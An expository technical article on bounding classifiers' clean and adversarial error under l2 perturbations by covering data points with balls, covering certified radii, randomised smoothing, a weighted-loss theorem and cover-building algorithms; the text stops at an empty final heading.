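# Bounding clean and adversarial error under l2 perturbations by covering data points with balls

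## What is bounded and what a ball around a data point proves

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Modern classifiers learn from labelled examples and often do well on new inputs of the same kind, but many fail when somebody deliberately makes a small change to an input. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. They have proposed many defences, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how a defence usually works against the known attacks until a stronger or better-tuned attack weakens it. A mathematical bound on the error avoids this problem because it holds whatever method the attacker uses.

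One way to bound clean and adversarial error is to treat each input as a point in space and draw balls around some of the data points until the balls together contain the whole dataset, or a stated share of it. Reasoning about these few balls, called a cover, can then replace reasoning about every point separately. Covers can be used to bound how badly a given model does under attack, how well any classifier could do, and how much error under attack must come with a given amount of ordinary error.

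### Clean error, the budget and adversarial error

Write f for the classifier and f* for the true labelling, the function that gives every input its correct label. Inputs x come from some probability distribution. The clean error of f (many papers call it the risk) is the probability that f mislabels an unmodified input:

clean error = Pr[ f(x) ≠ f*(x) ]

An input is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. The l2 norm of a list v is its Euclidean length, ‖v‖ = √(v₁² + … + v_d²), so the list (3, 4) has norm 5. The l2 distance between two inputs is the norm of their difference. When d is large, small changes to many numbers can add up to a large distance. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784, so adding 0.1 to every pixel moves it by 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, almost three times as far as switching one pixel from black (0) to white (1).

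The budget ε is the largest l2 distance by which the attacker may move an input. The adversarial error is the probability that some perturbation within the budget makes the classifier err. Such a perturbation counts even if no attacker could find it in reasonable time. With ε = 0, the adversarial error equals the clean error.

As a small example, suppose the inputs are single numbers, so l2 distance is the absolute difference, and the task is to say whether a number is positive. Ten numbers occur with equal probability: −1.8, −1.4, −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The classifier has learned a slightly wrong threshold and labels a number positive only if it is above 0.3. It mislabels only the input 0.1, so its clean error is 1/10. Now suppose the attacker has a budget of 0.4. The adversarial error then depends on a choice that the definition above left open.

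### Which label counts as correct after the perturbation

Suppose the attacker moves −0.2 to 0.1 and the classifier answers "not positive". That answer is right for the number the attacker started from and wrong for the number the classifier received. Two definitions of adversarial error are in common use, and they disagree about this case:

error-region version: Pr[ some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ f*(x′) ]

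original-label version: Pr[ some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ f*(x) ]

The error region is the set of inputs on which the classifier is wrong, here the numbers above 0 and up to 0.3. Under the error-region version, the attacker wins by pushing an input into that set, and can do so from −0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. Under the original-label version, −0.2 is safe because the attacker can move it only as far as 0.2, where the classifier still outputs "not positive". The difference between the versions is clearer for the perfect classifier, whose threshold is 0.

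| Classifier | Clean error | Adversarial error, error-region version | Adversarial error, original-label version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" above 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| "Positive" above 0 (the truth) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

So neither version is always larger. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point with a starker case, parity functions on bit strings. Flipping one relevant bit always flips the true label, so even the true function has an original-label adversarial error of 1 once the attacker can change a single bit.

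In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) take this kind of result as a reason to prefer the error-region definition, because a classifier that is never wrong should have no adversarial error. They also show that different definitions can give very different results on an ordinary learning problem. Their classifiers answer "yes" when every bit on some list equals 1, and the true rule has the same form with its own list. If the learned list has 100 bits, the true list has 5, and inputs are drawn uniformly, then by their formulas an attacker needs about 50 bit flips on average to change the classifier's answer, but at most 6 on average to reach an input that the classifier gets wrong.

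The original-label version is more practical because it needs only the label of the original data point, which the dataset supplies. The error-region version needs the true label of every perturbed point, and nobody has labelled those. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adopts the original-label version after noting this difficulty. The literature also calls error-region risk "exact-in-the-ball" risk, and original-label risk "constant-in-the-ball" or "corrupted-instance" risk.

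The two versions are equal when the true label never changes within distance ε of any input that can occur, a condition that Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity. In the example, it holds at ε = 0.05, where both versions give 0.1, and fails at ε = 0.4. It is a reasonable assumption for photographs and perturbations too small to see, but becomes less reasonable as ε grows. Bounds on a trained model, and bounds on every classifier at once, normally use the original-label version because they start from labelled data. Bounds that derive adversarial error from clean error use the error-region version.

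### The triangle-inequality step

Take a ball with centre c and covering radius r, and a data point x inside it, so that ‖x − c‖ ≤ r. The attacker replaces x by some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The triangle inequality (no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together) gives

‖x′ − c‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ + ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε + r

If a point lies in a ball of radius r, every l2 perturbation of it of size at most ε stays within r + ε of the ball's centre. Most of the bounds that use covers depend on this fact.

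In Euclidean space, the step is also tight for the ball as a whole. Expanding a set means adding all points within ε of it, and a ball of radius r around c expands to exactly the ball of radius r + ε. A point y at distance r + ε from c lies exactly ε from the point where the segment from c to y leaves the original ball, so an attacker who starts there can reach y. The step can be loose only because the data may not fill the ball.

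If the classifier makes the same prediction everywhere within r + ε of c, no perturbation of size at most ε can change its prediction for any point within r of c, including points that nobody has collected yet. *DeepSafe* (2017) similarly checks whole regions. It uses labels to group the training data into clusters, and a successful check covers every point in the region.

The guarantee at the centre of a ball comes from a certified radius, a distance from an input within which the model's prediction provably does not change. The true distance to the nearest input with a different prediction is usually too hard to compute. For standard neural networks with ReLU units, deciding exactly whether the prediction holds throughout a given neighbourhood is NP-complete, and no known method does this efficiently for every large network. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines the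 certified radius as a lower bound on the true one. One way to get such a bound is from a limit L on how fast the model's class scores can change. If moving the input by a distance t never moves the list of scores by more than L × t in l2 norm, then the gap between the two highest scores, divided by L√2, is a certified radius. With a gap of 2 and L = 1, the radius is about 1.41. A certified radius that is too small makes the resulting bound looser but never false, because it can only cause safe points to be counted as unsafe. Zhai and colleagues set the radius to zero wherever the model mislabels the input, while Brau and colleagues use it to express stability alone, so under their convention a model can have a large certified radius around a wrong answer, and a cover must check the label separately.

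In the example, the prediction at −1 does not change until the number passes 0.3, so 1.3 is a certified radius there. A ball of radius 0.8 around −1 contains all five negative numbers, and adding the perturbation of 0.4 gives 1.2, which is within the certified radius. A ball of radius 0.5 around 1.5 contains 1, 1.5 and 2. It requires a guarantee out to 0.9, and the threshold is 1.2 away. These two balls prove that the predictions for eight of the ten numbers stay correct under perturbation, so the original-label adversarial error is at most 0.2. A ball of radius 0.5 around 1 would include 0.5, but it cannot be used because it requires a guarantee out to 0.9 and the threshold is only 0.7 away.

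The same inequality can prove that errors exist. Any two points in a ball of radius ε/2 lie within ε of each other, so if the classifier mislabels one point in the ball, a perturbation of size at most ε can cause an error at every point there with the same true label. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, apply this to classifiers that reproduce all their training labels, including randomly flipped ones. Once the training set is large enough to put a flipped label into enough of the balls with substantial probability, the adversarial error is, with high probability, at least a quarter of the total probability of the region the balls cover. The required number of examples grows with the number of balls, which can increase exponentially with the dimension d when the balls must cover a whole region of space. Covering a finite dataset of n points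 takes at most n balls.

### Three questions and the direction of each answer

An upper bound on one model's adversarial error and a lower bound on every model's support opposite conclusions, though both are "bounds on adversarial error". The last column below uses the ten numbers with ε = 0.4.

| Question | What the bound limits | Direction | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| How badly can this model do? | The errors of one given classifier, clean or adversarial | Upper bound: the true value is no higher | At most 0.2 for the threshold at 0.3 (original-label) |
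| How well could any classifier do? | The adversarial error of every classifier | Lower bound: no classifier gets below it | At least 0.2 (original-label) |
| How much adversarial error does clean error of at least α entail? | The adversarial error of every classifier whose clean error is α or more | The least compatible value, hence a lower bound for those classifiers | At least 0.1 when α = 0.1 (error-region) |

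The lower bound of 0.2 for every classifier comes from conflicts, which are groups of differently labelled points whose ε-balls all share a point. Here −0.2 conflicts with 0.5, and −0.6 with 0.1, so any classifier fails on at least one point from each pair. The upper bound for the slightly wrong threshold equals this lower bound, so no classifier can beat that threshold at this budget under the original-label version. On real data a wide gap usually remains between the bounds, and the gap alone does not show whether the model is poor or one of the bounds is loose.

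Successful attacks also give a lower bound on a model's adversarial error, because each success is a real error, but failed attacks don't prove any comparable bound. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) describes attacks and proofs as approaching the same true value from opposite sides.

The exact answer to the question about clean error is the concentration function h(α, ε), the smallest probability that a set's expansion can have when the set itself has probability at least α. In the example, an error region containing only the number 2 has probability 0.1, and nothing else lies within 0.4 of it, which gives the 0.1 in the table. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, search image data for sets of probability at least α whose expansions have low probability. The probability of an expansion they find is only an upper bound on h, because another set may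 have a less probable expansion. It is therefore not a proven lower bound on every classifier's adversarial error, as h would be.

### What "certified" should mean

A deterministic proof about a finite sample is certain, but it applies only to that sample. If a method proves that a model answers correctly throughout the ε-balls around 6,000 of 10,000 test images, the adversarial error on those 10,000 images is at most 40%. The error could exceed 40% on images the model receives later, or even on a fresh sample from the same source.

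A statement about the population, meaning the whole distribution of inputs, has to allow for an unlucky sample. It should take a form such as "with confidence 99%, the adversarial error is at most 42%", where the extra two points are the margin from a confidence interval. Some methods add a separate chance of failure for each input. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, can issue a false certificate if the sampled noise is unrepresentative. Li and colleagues call this probabilistic verification and bound the failure probability for each input by a small number, such as 0.1%. Over 10,000 inputs, that still allows up to ten false certificates on average. A population bound that uses such certificates has to account for both chances of failure.

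Other estimates become exact only in the limit. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove results of both kinds for the concentration function. For a fixed and not too complicated family of candidate sets, they bound the probability that the value measured on a finite sample is far from the family's true value. For all possible sets, they prove convergence under conditions on how quickly the sample and the family grow. Convergence alone gives no error margin at any particular sample size.

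The term "certified" applies without qualification only to what a deterministic proof establishes, and only for the points that the proof covers. A statement about the population can be called certified if its confidence level is given with it. A figure that is exact only in the limit is an estimate, even if a theorem proves that it converges.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that the word is misleading even where the proof is sound. A certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, but the prediction may be wrong, and an attacker may already have tampered with the input. A classifier that gives every input the same answer has a certificate at every point. In the running example, the number 0.1 is classified wrongly but still has a certified radius of 0.2. The objection is serious for a deployed system, where nobody knows the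 true label of the incoming input. It has much less force for bounds computed on labelled data, because there a wrong answer counts as an error.

Rounding is a smaller concern, but it affects even deterministic proofs. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) distinguishes the radius that a theorem guarantees in exact arithmetic from the radius that a program computes. If rounding makes the computed radius slightly too large, the proof does not cover the excess, so a cover that sets r + ε equal to the computed radius includes points that the proof does not reach.

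## Bounding a trained model's errors from the centres of a cover

A cover lets an analyst bound a trained model's errors on a whole labelled dataset after certifying the model only at the centres. The procedure has four steps:

1. Build a class-pure cover, assigning each of the n data points to one ball that contains it and whose centre has the same label.
2. Run the model at each centre and compute its certified radius R there.
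3. Call a ball safe if the model predicts the centre's label and R is large enough. For clean error, R must be at least the covering radius r. For adversarial error, it must be at least r + ε.
4. Count the points assigned to balls that are not safe, and divide by n.

A centre can be a data point or a computed point, such as a cluster mean, which takes the label of the points assigned to it. Any data points the cover leaves out count as errors.

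The clean bound holds because every point assigned to a ball lies within r of its centre. If R is at least r, the model gives all these points the same prediction as the centre, and that prediction is correct. Errors can therefore occur only in the other balls:

clean error ≤ (points in balls where R < r or the model mislabels the centre) / n

An attacker can move a point in the ball to a distance of at most r + ε from the centre, by the triangle inequality. Replacing r by r + ε gives the bound for the original-label version of adversarial error:

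adversarial error ≤ (points in balls where R < r + ε or the model mislabels the centre) / n

Both bounds apply to the dataset itself, and say nothing yet about new inputs.

A covered point must have the same label as its centre. If a point with a different label lies within R of a centre, the certificate proves that the model gives both the same prediction. If that prediction is right for the centre, it is wrong for the point, so the certificate proves a clean error on that point, even though it rules out clean errors on points of the centre's own class within R.

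### An example with four balls

Suppose four balls cover 1,000 points, the model predicts correctly at all four centres, and the budget ε is 0.25.

| Ball | Points | r | r + ε | R | Safe for clean error | Safe for adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| B | 300 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.7 | yes | no |
| C | 200 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| D | 100 | 0.8 | 1.05 | 0.5 | no | no |

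Only ball D fails the clean test, so the clean error is at most 100/1,000 = 10%. Balls B and D fail the adversarial test, so the adversarial error is at most 400/1,000 = 40%.

For an ordinary network, the clean bound is of little use on labelled data, since running the model once on each of the 1,000 points gives the exact clean error. The bound is more useful when each prediction takes a lot of computation, as with randomised smoothing, or when the balls will later be needed to give guarantees for points that nobody has collected yet.

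### Testing each point by its own distance

Ball B misses the adversarial test by 0.05, so all 300 of its points count as possible errors. Testing each point separately avoids most of this loss. A point at distance d from its ball's centre stays within d + ε of that centre after perturbation, so it is safe whenever d + ε ≤ R. Every point within 0.45 of the centre passes this test in ball B, as does every point within 0.25 of the centre in ball D. For clean error, the test is d ≤ R.

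The refinement requires no further certification. Building the cover usually involves computing the distances already, and otherwise computing them takes far less computation than certification. Because d is never larger than r, the new bound is never worse than the old one. It also doesn't depend on the covering radius. Each point has a certified radius of R − d, so one set of certificates gives a bound for every budget. A point's certified radius can also be the largest value of R − d over all correctly predicted centres that share its label.

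How much this helps depends on where the points lie inside their balls. If they fill the balls evenly in two dimensions, 81% of the points in ball B lie within 0.45 of the centre and about 10% of those in ball D lie within 0.25. The adversarial bound then falls from 40% to about 15%. In ten dimensions, evenly spread points lie mostly near the surface, so the bound falls only to about 30%, and in a hundred dimensions it stays at 40%. Real data do not fill balls evenly, but this effect is a reason to expect less from the refinement on high-dimensional data.

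### Chen and Selvan's weighted loss

The inequality for error counts is a special case of one that Chen and Selvan (2024) prove for losses in *Is Adversarial Training with Compressed Datasets Effective?*. A loss ℓ is a non-negative number that measures how bad a prediction is for a given label. Chen and Selvan wanted to reduce the computation that adversarial training needs by running it on a small subset of the data. They choose the smallest subset for which balls of radius η centred on its points contain the whole dataset, and weight each centre by the number of data points in its ball.

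Write xᵢ and yᵢ for the data points and their labels, cⱼ and zⱼ for the centres and theirs, and qⱼ for the number of data points within η of cⱼ. The theorem is

(1/n) Σᵢ max{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ≤ (1/n) Σⱼ qⱼ max{‖δ‖ ≤ ε + η} ℓ(f(cⱼ + δ), zⱼ)

The left side is the adversarial loss on the full data at budget ε, and the right side is the weighted adversarial loss on the centres at the larger budget ε + η.

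For each data point, the proof takes a centre within η that has the same label. By the triangle inequality, the ε-ball around the data point lies inside the ball of radius ε + η around that centre. The proof then groups the sum on the left by ball and replaces each point's worst loss with the worst loss in the larger ball around its centre, which is at least as large. All the points in one ball then contribute the same number, so multiplying by qⱼ completes the proof.

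The replacement step needs the labels to agree, because otherwise it compares losses measured against different labels. According to the proof, the cover supplies a same-label centre for every point. Chen and Selvan's definition requires that the balls of radius ε + η around differently labelled centres do not overlap, but this restricts only the centres, so a point can still lie next to a centre of another class.

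The inequality can fail with just three points on a line. Suppose a point at 0 has label A, points at 0.1 and 5 have label B, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.04, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The points at 0 and 5 form a smallest cover, and their balls of radius 0.14 are far apart. A model that predicts A below 2 and B above 2 makes no error within 0.14 of either centre, so the right side is 0. But the model mislabels the point at 0.1, so the left side is 1/3.

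One easy repair is to require η < Δ, where Δ is the class separation. Since the centres are data points, any centre within η of a point then has the same label as that point. In their conclusion, Chen and Selvan state the separation condition for the data instead of the centres, and in that form it implies Δ > 2(ε + η), which is more than enough. Another easy repair is to cover each class separately, which requires no separation between the classes.

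With a class-pure cover, separation is still useful because it allows the right side of the inequality to be small. If two differently labelled centres have overlapping balls of radius ε + η, every classifier is wrong somewhere in at least one of those balls, so under the 0–1 loss the bound cannot fall below the smaller of their two weights divided by n. The inequality still holds but may be uninformative, as in Chen and Selvan's experiments on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), where the covering radii were too large to meet the separation condition.

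The weights can also loosen the bound. The proof equates the regrouped sum with the original, which is correct only if every point lies in exactly one ball. A point in three balls is counted three times. Because losses are non-negative, the extra terms only enlarge the right side, so the theorem still holds with "at most" in place of the equals sign, but the bound becomes looser. In the four-ball example, suppose 60 of ball A's points also lie in ball B. Counting them in both raises the weight of ball B to 360 and the adversarial bound from 40% to 46%, although membership in ball A already guarantees that those 60 points are safe. With enough overlap, the bound can exceed 100%. Assigning each point to a single same-label centre avoids this by making the weights add up to n.

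Under the 0–1 loss with each point assigned once, the theorem gives the same adversarial bound as the counting procedure with a common radius η. This requires computing the maximum loss over each ball, which Chen and Selvan approximate during training with projected gradient descent, an attack that searches for a perturbation with a high loss. The attack can miss the worst perturbation, so the result is only an estimate. Using a certified radius at each centre instead gives a proven bound.

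### What certifying only the centres saves

Certifying n points one by one requires n certificates, while using a cover with m balls requires m certificates, plus the work of computing the distances and building the cover. The reduction matters most for randomised smoothing, where each certificate takes a lot of computation.

The noise in each copy of the input is usually Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. If the model gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability at least p, then R = σΦ⁻¹(p) is a certified radius, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. Nobody can compute this probability exactly for a neural network, so the method uses a lower confidence limit from the sampled votes as p.

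*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports how long certification takes with 100,000 noisy copies per input on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor. Standard smoothing took 9.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 123.5 seconds for an image from ImageNet, which has larger photographs. At the CIFAR-10 rate, certifying all 10,000 test images takes about 27 hours, and certifying 500 centres takes 82 minutes. Computing the distances between 500 centres and 10,000 images takes seconds. *RRISE* (2026) cites about 110 seconds per image from the original 2019 work on smoothing, and describes per-input sampling as still the computationally demanding step.

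Faster variants reduce the absolute saving. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, Betting CS, which uses more efficient confidence intervals, took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and certified about as many images as standard smoothing. At that rate, all 10,000 images would take 3.3 hours. Their own method took 0.7 seconds per image, but it samples from an approximation to the smoothed model's output. Their theorem bounds the approximation error only under assumptions and up to an unspecified constant, so the method's radii are better treated as estimates.

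With fewer inputs to certify, an analyst can also use more noisy copies of each one, which allows the larger radii that a cover needs. At a 0.1% chance of failure, even if every copy receives the same label, R cannot exceed 2.46σ with 1,000 copies or 3.81σ with 100,000. Fewer certificates also mean fewer false ones on average, but a false certificate at the centre of ball A would affect 400 points at once. Setting the failure probability at each of 500 centres to 0.002% is safer, because all 500 certificates then hold together with 99% confidence.

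None of this helps with Lipschitz networks, whose certificates come from a limit on how fast the class scores can change. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales such networks to between one and two billion parameters. Certifying a point takes no more computation than running the model on it, because the certificate needs only the class scores. Brau and colleagues also note that for a network with Lipschitz constant 1, the gap between the two highest scores shrinks by at most √2 per unit of distance. The certified radius is this gap divided by √2, so it falls by at most d over a distance d. If a point lies at distance d from a centre with certified radius R, the point's own certified radius is therefore at least R − d, the radius it would inherit from the centre.

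The same holds for smoothing if the probabilities are exact. By the argument behind the smoothing formula, a label with probability p at the centre has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) at distance d. Applying σΦ⁻¹ to this bound gives R − d again. A cover can therefore reduce the sampling needed, but it cannot certify more than exact direct certificates would.

### Enlarging one certificate with its neighbours

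Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022), in *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, also use the triangle inequality, but they spend extra computation to enlarge the certificate of a single input. Take an input x₁ with certified radius r₁ and a neighbour x₂ with radius r₂ and the same prediction. If the ball around x₂ contains the ball around x₁, then r₂ − ‖x₂ − x₁‖ is also a certified radius for x₁, and may be larger than r₁. With r₁ = 0.30, r₂ = 0.45 and a distance of 0.1, the radius grows to 0.35. They use a gradient-based search to look for the neighbour that gives the largest radius.

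They then add a third ball near the point on the boundary of x₂'s ball that is closest to x₁. An adversarial example would have to lie outside both balls, so the certificate can grow again. Going further is impractical because the number of balls needed to enclose the remaining gap grows exponentially with the dimension. A separate improvement is to ignore the parts of a ball outside the valid pixel range of 0 to 1.

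The reported gains are moderate. The certified radius increased for more than 80% of images in Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, by about 5% on average. For CIFAR-10 models trained with MACER, Zhai and colleagues' method for enlarging certified radii during training, the share of images certified at a given radius rose by about 4 percentage points. Computing time rose much more, from 0.08 to 0.12 seconds for an ordinary certificate to between 0.66 and 7.95 seconds for an enlarged one, with 1,000 noisy copies per evaluation.

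The part of the gain that comes from a single neighbour is doubtful. Exact smoothing radii at two points 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.1, so radii of 0.30 and 0.45 cannot both be exact. With exact probabilities, one neighbour never improves the certificate, so any measured improvement must come from how the probabilities are estimated. A search that evaluates many neighbours and keeps the largest sampled radius needs a confidence level that holds for all of them together, or it will favour radii that are too large by chance. This objection does not apply to gains from combining several balls or from the limits on pixel values.

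### Whether the saving survives in pixel space

A cover reduces the number of certificates needed only if each ball contains many points and is still small enough to certify. A typical point must therefore lie within R − ε of its ball's centre.

On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues report that standard smoothing with σ = 0.5 and noise-augmented training correctly certified 41.4% of images at radius 0.5 and 21.8% at radius 1. The strongest sampling-based method in their comparison, UCAN, reached 74.0% at radius 1. With R = 1 and ε = 0.25, a centre can cover images up to 0.75 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so two images 0.75 apart differ by a root mean square of 0.75/√3,072 = 0.0135 per number, or about 3.5 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Even with R = 2, the difference can be only about 8 steps. Near-duplicates can be this close, but different photographs of cats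 or lorries rarely will be.

In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) measured the l∞ distance, the largest difference in any one pixel, from each MNIST test image to its nearest neighbour. The closest pair was 0.33 apart, and most were much further apart. The l2 distance is never smaller than the l∞ distance, so 0.33 is also a lower bound for l2. It is a weak bound, because the l2 distance is already about 1.5 if only 20 of the 784 pixels differ by 0.33.

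At these radii, a cover of either dataset would need nearly as many balls as there are images, so it would save almost nothing. Experiments with cruder covers suggest the same. *DeepSafe* grouped the 60,000 MNIST training images into 7,553 single-label clusters using l1 distance (the sum of absolute pixel differences), and 3,029 of those clusters held a single image. The verifier then checked the ten densest clusters and found adversarial examples in all of them.

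The approach did better on a collision-avoidance network for unmanned aircraft, where the inputs have only five dimensions. About 2.66 million inputs fell into 7,246 clusters, about 367 per cluster, and the verifier proved 18 of the 40 densest clusters safe. It checked each cluster only out to the average distance from the centre, which leaves out the more distant points. The solver could also handle l1 but not l2 distance, and in five dimensions an l1 ball of radius r contains an l2 ball of radius only r/√5, or about 0.45r. The 18 successes therefore do not translate directly into an l2 error bound, but they suggest that covers suit low-dimensional data with many examples.

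### Sharing proofs between inputs by other means

Recent work tends to look for similarity inside the network instead. Images that are far apart in pixel space may produce similar values in later layers, where the network has discarded much of what distinguishes them. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen analyse each input's ball separately up to an intermediate layer, then merge small groups of balls from the same class and verify the rest of the network for each group at once. If the joint proof fails, their system, BaVerLy, removes one suspect ball, analyses it alone and continues with the others. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking the balls one by one, and at best 4.1 times as fast. When they merged the balls of similar images in the input layer, the proof failed for most balls. Their experiments use l∞ balls, so the speed results do not apply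 to l2, but a pixel-space cover faces the same difficulty as merging in the input layer.

They also describe an earlier method, the shared certificates of Fischer and colleagues (2022), which is closer to a cover. It verifies several thousand training inputs and turns the results into regions in an intermediate layer. Analysis of a new input can stop early if its region there falls inside a stored one. Preparing the regions takes hours, and the method works only with verifiers that may fail to prove a true statement. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) studies a similar reuse of stored regions, but only among queries about a single image, and suggests reuse across several inputs as future work.

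*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces the sampling for a smoothing certificate with a proxy that needs one run of the model. It gives up the guarantee for each individual input and instead bounds how often the proxy is wrong on average over inputs. In one setting, this cut the computation for certification alone by a factor of 1,950, and the total from 2,000 runs of the model to 51. The average guarantee is too weak for someone who must rely on one particular prediction, but it is enough for an error bound because adversarial error is itself an average over inputs. If at most a share α of inputs receive a false certificate, the adversarial error is at most α plus the share of inputs that the model mislabels or the proxy does not certify. For high-dimensional images, this looks like a more promising way to reduce computation than a cover, because it does not require any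 two images to be close together.

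## Choosing the centres and radii of a cover

The bounds on a trained model hold for any class-pure cover, but the choice of cover affects how many centres need certificates and how tight the bound is. A cover with fewer balls needs larger ones, and a larger ball is less likely to pass the test R ≥ r + ε. An analyst can fix a common radius η and look for the fewest balls, or fix the number of balls k and look for the smallest radius.

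### The two optimisation problems

Suppose every centre must be one of the n data points. Set aᵢⱼ = 1 if points xᵢ and xⱼ have the same label and lie within η of each other, and aᵢⱼ = 0 otherwise. Let sⱼ = 1 if xⱼ is a centre and 0 if it is not. The fewest balls of radius η then come from an integer program:

minimise s₁ + … + sₙ, subject to aᵢ₁s₁ + … + aᵢₙsₙ ≥ 1 for every i

Each constraint requires at least one centre of the right class within η of xᵢ. Chen and Selvan use the same program, but their matrix depends only on distance. The label condition makes the cover class-pure and lets a solver treat each class separately.

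Finding the smallest radius at which k balls cover the data is the k-centre problem, which minimises the largest distance from any data point to its nearest centre. *Cold PAWS* (2023) describes it as a classic NP-hard problem. Chen and Selvan solve it by bisection. They pick a trial radius η, test whether k balls of that radius can cover the data, and try a smaller radius if they can or a larger one if they cannot. This works because increasing η never increases the number of balls needed. If the centres are data points, the smallest radius always equals the distance between two of the points, so the search only has to try those distances. Ten thousand points have about 50 million such distances, and bisection needs at most 26 tests to find the smallest one that works.

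Each test may still take a long time, because the fixed-radius problem is NP-hard too. Chen and Selvan used Gurobi, a commercial solver. They point out that the program's size depends on the number of points, not on the dimension d, and that the same cover can be used for every model.

Finding a set of points that all lie more than 2η apart is an easy way to check how far a cover is from the optimum. No ball of radius η can contain two of these points, so every cover needs at least as many balls as there are points in the set.

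### Greedy cover

For a fixed radius, greedy cover needs less computation. It chooses the data point whose ball contains the most points, removes those points, and repeats this with the remaining points until none are left.

The number of balls exceeds the optimum by at most a logarithmic factor. Suppose m balls are enough. At every step, these m balls together contain all the remaining points, so at least one of them contains a share of 1/m or more. The greedy choice removes at least as many. After t steps, the number of points left is therefore at most

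n(1 − 1/m)ᵗ ≤ n e^(−t/m)

Once t reaches m ln n, the right side is at most 1, so the left side is below 1 and no points remain. For n = 10,000, ln n is 9.2, so the greedy cover uses at most about 9.2 times as many balls as the optimum. A sharper analysis replaces ln n with 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/s, where s is the largest number of points in any ball. If no ball contains more than 100 points, the factor is at most 5.2.

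### Farthest-first traversal

Farthest-first traversal chooses centres for a fixed number of balls, k. It starts from any data point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from its nearest centre until there are k centres. Its covering radius is at most twice the smallest possible with k balls.

To see why, let g be the final radius. Some point lies at distance g from its nearest centre, and the k centres are at least g apart because the method added each one at least that far from the earlier ones. So every two of these k + 1 points are at least g apart. The best k balls must contain all of them, so two must share a ball. Two points in a ball of radius r are at most 2r apart, so g is at most twice the best radius.

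To get a class-pure cover, the method can start with one centre in each class and measure each point's distance only to centres with its own label. The factor of two still holds. The same procedure works for a fixed η if it continues until every point lies within η of a centre.

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, use farthest-first traversal to choose which images people should label next. They then improve the result with an integer program that tests whether a smaller radius is possible. They measure distances in a neural network's last layer before classification. An analyst can also choose centres for a certificate this way, but must then compute the covering radii from distances between the original inputs.

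### k-means and random selection

k-means alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points. It minimises the sum of squared distances, so it gives no guarantee about the largest distance. For a class-pure cover, it must run separately in each class.

The centres of a cover don't have to be data points, and choosing other centres can make the balls smaller. Two points at distance 1 need a radius of 1 if one of them is the centre, but only 0.5 if the centre is halfway between them. This freedom can reduce the radius by at most a factor of two, because moving each centre to any data point in its ball and doubling the radius gives a valid cover with data-point centres. The centre of the smallest enclosing ball can also need a smaller radius than the mean. For three points at 0 and one at 1, the mean is 0.25 and needs a radius of 0.75,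 while the centre of the smallest enclosing ball is 0.5 and needs a radius of only 0.5.

Free centres can make the balls smaller, but a smaller ball doesn't help if its centre fails the certification test. The mean of several photographs is a blurred image unlike anything in the training data, so the model may mislabel it or have a small certified radius there.

Random selection uses k randomly chosen data points as centres and then computes the radius needed for the cover. It gives no guarantee on that radius, but it is unlikely to miss a dense region completely. If a region contains 1% of the data, the probability that 500 independent draws all miss it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

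### Time and memory

The table gives the order of growth for n points in d dimensions, with memory counted beyond the data itself.

| Method | Time | Memory | Guarantee | Allowed centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program | n²d for the distances, then exponential in n at worst | n² | Fewest balls, or smallest radius with bisection | Data points or another finite list |
| Greedy cover | n²d | n² | About ln n times the fewest balls | Data points or another finite list |
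| Farthest-first | nkd | n | Twice the smallest radius | Data points |
| k-means | nkd per round | n + kd | None on the radius | Any point |
| Random selection | nkd to measure the radius | n | None on the radius | Data points |

The main limit on the first two methods is the number of distances, which grows quadratically with the number of points. The 60,000 MNIST training images form 1.8 billion pairs, whose distances take 7.2 gigabytes at four bytes each. Handling the ten classes separately reduces this to about 0.7 gigabytes. A million points in a single class would need 2 terabytes. Storing only the pairs within η takes less memory when η is small, and recomputing distances as needed saves memory but takes longer. Farthest-first with 500 centres computes only 30 million distances for MNIST and stores one number per image, the distance to the nearest centre so far.

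### Twelve points in the plane

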